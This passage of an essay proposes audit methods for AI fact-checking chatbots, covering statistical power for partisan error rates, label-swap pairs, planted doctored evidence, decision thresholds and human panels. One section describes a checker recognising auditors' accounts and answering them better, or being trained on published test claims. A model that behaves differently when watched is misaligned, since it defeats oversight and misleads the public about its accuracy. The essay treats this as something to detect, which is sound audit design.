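Many audits query a model through its API, which can behave differently from the public product, as Renault and colleagues found with Grok. The auditors should test their claims on the public version, using ordinary accounts with no history. They should save the whole answer, the date, the sources and, where possible, the checker's restatement of the claim. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) argues that tests should cover every stage of fact-checking, since an early mistake can make the final verdict wrong.

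Auditors can't tell a real change from random variation with a single run. AlDahoul and Zaki happened to submit their prompts for three Claude models twice while working on *From Leniency to Suspicion*, and 96% to 97% of the verdicts matched. Those models had no web search. A public bot that reads new pages each time will probably vary more, so the auditors should ask it about at least some claims several times.

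The Stanford Cyber Policy Center warns that results may shift as companies update their models. A pass should therefore expire when a company changes the model, its instructions or its search system. Between full audits, auditors could rerun a few hundred claims every week to catch sudden changes.

### 4. Measure calibration and both error rates for each party

*Polistemics* measures even-handedness between parties separately from the quality of individual answers, because a high average can hide worse treatment of some parties. For each party, a fact-checking audit should report the share of true claims the model calls false, the share of false claims it calls true, and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

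Comparing the parties takes far more claims than most studies have used. Suppose a bot wrongly calls false 10% of one party's true claims and 13% of the other's. The auditors want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power. They also want no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference if none exists. The number of true claims they need from each party is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

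Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With error rates of 10% and 13%, the audit needs about 1,770 true claims per party.

The next table shows what smaller studies can detect, assuming that half the posts are true and half come from each party:

| Posts in the study | True posts per party | If one party's rate is 10%, rate the other needs for an 80% chance of detection |
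|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 42% |
| 200 | 50 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 19% |
| 7,080 | 1,770 | 13% |

A study of 100 to 200 posts can therefore detect a grossly unfair bot, but it will miss most smaller biases. With the 188 posts that fact-checkers rated for Renault and colleagues, the chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 13% would be about 7%, barely more than the 5% chance of a false alarm. Finding no gap between the parties in such a study is almost no evidence of fairness. The study is more useful for measuring overall accuracy, which 188 posts can estimate to within about seven percentage points.

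Real requests also include false, mixed and unanswerable claims, so if 40% of the sampled posts are true, as Grok's answers suggest, the auditors need about 4,425 posts from each party. Niwa and colleagues spent about $7.50 per claim on three annotators. At the same rate per judgement, a panel of 12 would cost about $30 per claim, or roughly $265,000 for all 8,850 posts. Political claims may take longer to judge, but a large platform could afford even several times this amount.

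If the panel makes mistakes, the auditors need even more claims. Suppose that one in ten of the claims the panel calls true is really false, and that the bot rejects 85% of these. The measured rejection rates would then be 17.5% and 20.2% instead of 10% and 13%, and the auditors would need about 3,290 claims per party. Asking the bot about one claim ten times, or including ten posts that repeat the same rumour, doesn't count as testing ten claims.

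### 5. Swap the speaker's party

If the bot makes more mistakes about one party, the auditors won't know whether it is reacting to the party's name. They can test this with fewer claims by using minimal pairs, which are two versions of a claim that differ only in the party label. If the label changed the verdict in only 2% of pairs, roughly the rate AlDahoul and Zaki found for the poster's job, about 1,570 pairs would be enough to detect a one-point tilt against one party. Detecting a one-point difference in error rates between separate sets of claims, such as 10% and 11%, would take about 14,750 true claims per party.

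The controls described earlier are only part of the test. For each commercial model, AlDahoul and Zaki used 12,800 prompts that varied the job, 3,200 that varied the star sign and 1,600 that varied the poster's record of false posts. They also required a usable answer to at least 90% of the prompts that asked for a verdict.

Swapping labels is harder with a public bot, because auditors would have to post false claims from invented Republican and Democratic accounts. It would be better for the company to provide a private copy of the current system. Auditors could check that the copy is genuine by comparing its answers with the public bot's.

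### 6. Plant conflicting and outdated evidence

If auditors supply only good evidence, they can't tell whether the checker evaluates its sources or accepts whatever it retrieves. They should use the private copy to add a doctored page to the search results for some claims, an outdated page for others, and several copies of one false story for a third group. They can then measure, as Sun and colleagues did, how often the checker keeps a correct verdict and how often it corrects a wrong one. The planted pages should be equally convincing for both parties' claims, and the auditors should report the results by party.

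The audit should also require the checker to find good evidence itself. In the tests by Niwa and colleagues, the differences between models tripled when the models had to choose a source instead of reading a supplied passage. An auditor who supplies the right passage could rate two checkers about equal even though one is much worse at searching.

The wording of the question can mislead a model too. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true. For example, one asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Since every story was false, a chatbot that disputed everything would have scored perfectly. An audit should therefore include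 true stories that sound like propaganda.

### 7. Give the same claims to people

An error rate of 10% may be better than the alternatives, even if it sounds bad. We can't tell from existing fact-checks, because outlets choose different claims to check. Markowitz and colleagues found that even among Donald Trump's false and misleading statements, the *Washington Post* had checked only 77.4% of those that PolitiFact had.

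The auditors should hire professional fact-checkers who are not on the panel to judge a random part of the sample, and score them against the panel in the same way as the model. One group could have a few minutes for each claim and another a full day, which would show how much accuracy people lose when they work closer to a bot's speed.

For Community Notes, the auditors can record whether and when a note appeared, and whether the panel agreed with it. They should also count posts without a note. Only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample had a displayed note, so a comparison limited to those would leave out nearly all the posts users asked about.

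### 8. Fix the rules in advance and let outsiders run the test

Outsiders can't rerun Forum AI's grading, and OpenAI and Anthropic grade their own models for political bias. In a better audit, the auditors would publish the sampling method, the measures and the pass marks before collecting any answers. The audited company could correct factual errors in the report but not block its publication. Afterwards, the auditors would release the claims, the evidence and every panel vote so that others could repeat the analysis.

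Under the European Fact-Checking Standards Network's *Code of Standards*, two outside assessors examine each organisation that applies to join the network, and neither knows who the other is. Two teams could audit a language model in the same way, each drawing its own sample of claims.

Outside auditors also need access. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. One reason, according to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, was that X's terms of service bar researchers from collecting public data independently. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* says X had 90 working days to fix its arrangements for researchers. A company that wants the public to trust its fact-checker should give auditors access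 without having to be fined first.

### Higher standards for more powerful uses

How sure a checker should be depends on what happens when it is wrong. Let W be the harm from wrongly treating a true claim as false, and M the harm from failing to act against a false one. Acting on a "false" verdict does more good than harm on average if:

chance that the claim is false > W / (W + M)

In the chatbot experiment by He, Horne and Nevo, wrongly rejecting a true headline did about 1.5 times as much damage to readers' trust as wrongly accepting a false one. For a chatbot choosing between "true" and "false", that gives a threshold of 1.5 / 2.5 = 60%. If a wrong label on a post is four times as harmful as a missing one, the threshold is 80%. If wrongly reducing a post's reach is 19 times as harmful as leaving it alone, the threshold is 95%. The last two ratios are value judgements, and so are most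 of the limits in this table:

| Use of the verdict | Minimum confidence in "false" | True claims called false, for either party | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform a reader who asks | 60% | At most 10% | At most 5 points |
| Label a post | 80% | At most 5% | At most 3 points |
| Reduce a post's reach | 95% | At most 1% | At most 1 point |

The checker's confidence has to be calibrated separately for each party, and the limit on the gap between parties should also apply to the false claims it misses.

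The lowest standard is enough for a private answer, because the reader can question it. But a wrong answer can still do harm. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people had little confidence in their beliefs, models arguing for false claims were as persuasive as models arguing for true ones. People probably ask chatbots mostly about things they are unsure of.

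Labels affect far more people, and missing labels can also mislead, because some people assume a post without a warning has passed a check. A platform that labels posts should therefore make clear which ones it hasn't checked.

Reducing a post's reach is the hardest use to justify, because readers can't question a verdict they never see. Fact-checkers are cautious about going beyond labels. A statement on Poynter's website says "a false claim should not be removed solely because it is false", though it adds that platforms shouldn't reward false claims with virality. Even if a model meets the standard, a person should review its decisions, and platforms should tell posters about them and allow appeals.

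The auditors should require strong evidence that the checker is within each limit, so that a company can't pass by running a test too small to detect a problem. In a test of 1,770 true claims, the checker could wrongly reject at most ten for the auditors to be 95% confident that its real rate is below 1%. For the gap between the parties, the whole 95% interval should fall within the limit. If the checker wrongly rejects 10% of each party's true claims, a test with 1,770 true claims per party would give an interval of about two points either side of zero, and the checker would meet the first standard. With 47 per party, the interval would be about 12 points either side, and the checker would fail.

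Besides scoring well, an AI checker should have to meet the same requirements as members of the International Fact-Checking Network. *The commitments of the Code of Principles* lists 31 criteria for those members. They must apply the same standards whoever made a claim, set out the evidence on both sides, give enough detail for readers to repeat the check, and correct mistakes openly. Correcting mistakes would be a big change for chatbots, which don't normally go back to tell people that an earlier answer was wrong.

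### No panel is neutral

One objection is that the panel only replaces an argument about the model's bias with one about the judges' bias. Choosing equal numbers from each party doesn't make the panel neutral, since the parties may not be equally well informed and many people belong to neither. Allen and colleagues found that people who preferred the Democrats agreed more with the fact-checkers, so who sits on a panel can affect its verdicts.

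Auditors can't remove this problem, but they can show how much it matters by also calculating the error rates with only the Republican judges, then with only the Democratic ones. If the checker passes with one party's judges and fails with the other's, it shouldn't be given the more powerful uses, and the auditors should publish the disputed claims.

People may also accept a panel without thinking it neutral. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), 3,000 Americans rated the legitimacy of different ways of deciding whether online content was harmfully misleading. They were told to imagine that they disagreed with the decision, which makes this a demanding test. On a seven-point scale, small panels of subject experts averaged 4.2 and professional fact-checkers 4.1. A computer algorithm averaged 3.0, only slightly higher than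 the 2.8 for a coin flip.

Groups of ordinary people scored about as well as experts if they were large, had passed a test of news knowledge and could discuss the content. In an audit, though, a confident member can sway the others during discussion. The panel could vote privately, discuss the claim and vote again, and the auditors could publish both results. The survey dates from 2023, and opinions of AI may have changed, but it suggests that people might accept a model's verdicts more readily if they knew that a panel like this had tested the model.

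### Companies will train on the test

Any test that matters gives companies a reason to prepare their models for it. The auditors should therefore publish the method but keep the claims secret until after each test, and use new ones each time. Users on X make so many fact-checking requests that the auditors won't run out of claims. The auditors can also compare a model's scores on published claims with its scores on new ones. A much higher score on the published claims would suggest that the company had trained the model on the answers.

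A company that trains its model to do better on fresh claims drawn at random from real requests is improving the product. It would be more worrying if the company recognised the auditors' accounts and gave them better answers. With a public bot, the auditors can avoid this by scoring replies it has already given to ordinary users. They can then ask about the same posts from their own accounts and compare the answers, but they would have to ask before new evidence appears.

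If the questions are secret, critics can't inspect them before the test. A reasonable compromise is to publish them promptly afterwards, with a way to challenge the panel's verdicts. Huang and colleagues number the versions of their answer key and attach each score to a version, so a later correction doesn't silently change an old result.

### Contested claims and the case against any arbiter

Some people would object that contested claims should have no arbiter, because a "true" or "false" verdict presents one side's judgement as fact. A model used by millions of people makes this worse, because it can repeat the same judgement in all their conversations, whereas newspapers and fact-checkers sometimes disagree with one another. *Polistemics* gives a democratic version of this argument, which is that citizens need to be able to form and revise their own beliefs, and a model undermines that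 ability when it presents ambiguous evidence as settled.

This objection is right about verdicts on contested claims. The audit should count a verdict of "true" or "false" as an error when the panel remains divided, and give credit for an answer that explains the disagreement and its sources. But somebody has to decide which claims are contested. If loud disagreement were enough, any organised group could protect a falsehood by disputing it. It is better to use the panel's votes after it has seen the evidence, though the cut-off is arbitrary. If 80% agreement makes a claim settled, a claim with 79% is treated differently for no good reason, so the auditors should show how the results change at 70% and 90%.

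A checker could also be biased in which claims it treats as contested. It might call one party's disputed claims false while describing the other party's as matters of debate. The auditors can detect this by comparing how often it gives a firm verdict on each party's contested claims.

The broader objection to using models as fact-checkers is about authority, so no accuracy score can resolve it. Even a model that was right 99% of the time would be a poor final judge if people couldn't question its reasons or appeal its decisions. This is a strong argument against letting a model decide alone what people may see, but a much weaker one against a model that gives its evidence to someone who asked, because that person still decides what to believe.

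### What people would use instead

The best argument for AI fact-checkers is that most people wouldn't otherwise get a careful human check. Of the posts that Wack and Warren studied, 84.4% had no Community Note, displayed or not. Grok typically replied in 59 seconds, while displayed notes typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. Only 5.7% of displayed notes were visible before that request.

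There are too few professional fact-checkers to answer the requests people send to language models. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of Fact Checkers* (2026) surveyed 141 organisations, 77.5% of the network's members, which implies about 180 members worldwide. If they shared the 1.56 million requests that Grok and Perplexity received in about eight months, each would get about 36 a day, counting only questions in English on X. Many requests are duplicates, but the European network requires its members to publish an average of only four fact-checks a month.

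NPR's test suggests that chatbots can be better than the search engines many people would otherwise use. The six chatbots correctly debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time, and they were less likely than ordinary search results to leave a story completely unchallenged. AI summaries at the top of search pages failed this way more often, so the advantage doesn't extend to every AI product. The comparison was lenient for both search engines and chatbots. A page of results passed if even one relevant link didn't repeat the falsehood, and a caveat in the sixth paragraph could keep a chatbot's answer from counting as a complete failure.

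The test covered only false stories, so it can't show that chatbots beat search engines on the mix of claims people ask about. The seventh step of the audit could test this by including search results.

Supporters of AI checkers can also object that models are being held to a standard that human fact-checkers don't have to meet. None of the fact-checkers' 31 criteria sets a maximum error rate, and few human fact-checkers have had their verdicts tested against a mixed panel. If a model passed an audit that human fact-checkers had never taken, people would have better evidence about its accuracy than about theirs. That would be a good reason to use the model to answer questions and perhaps to label posts.

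But the model may depend on the fact-checkers it competes with, since chatbots often find their answers in published fact-checks. According to PolitiFact, Angie Drobnic Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told a 2026 conference that AI-generated summaries were undercutting fact-checkers' business models. If AI checkers drive some of these organisations out of business, the AI checkers could become less accurate. The auditors should therefore report a separate score for claims that no fact-checker had covered when the model answered. A platform that relies on fact-checkers' work should also help pay for that work.
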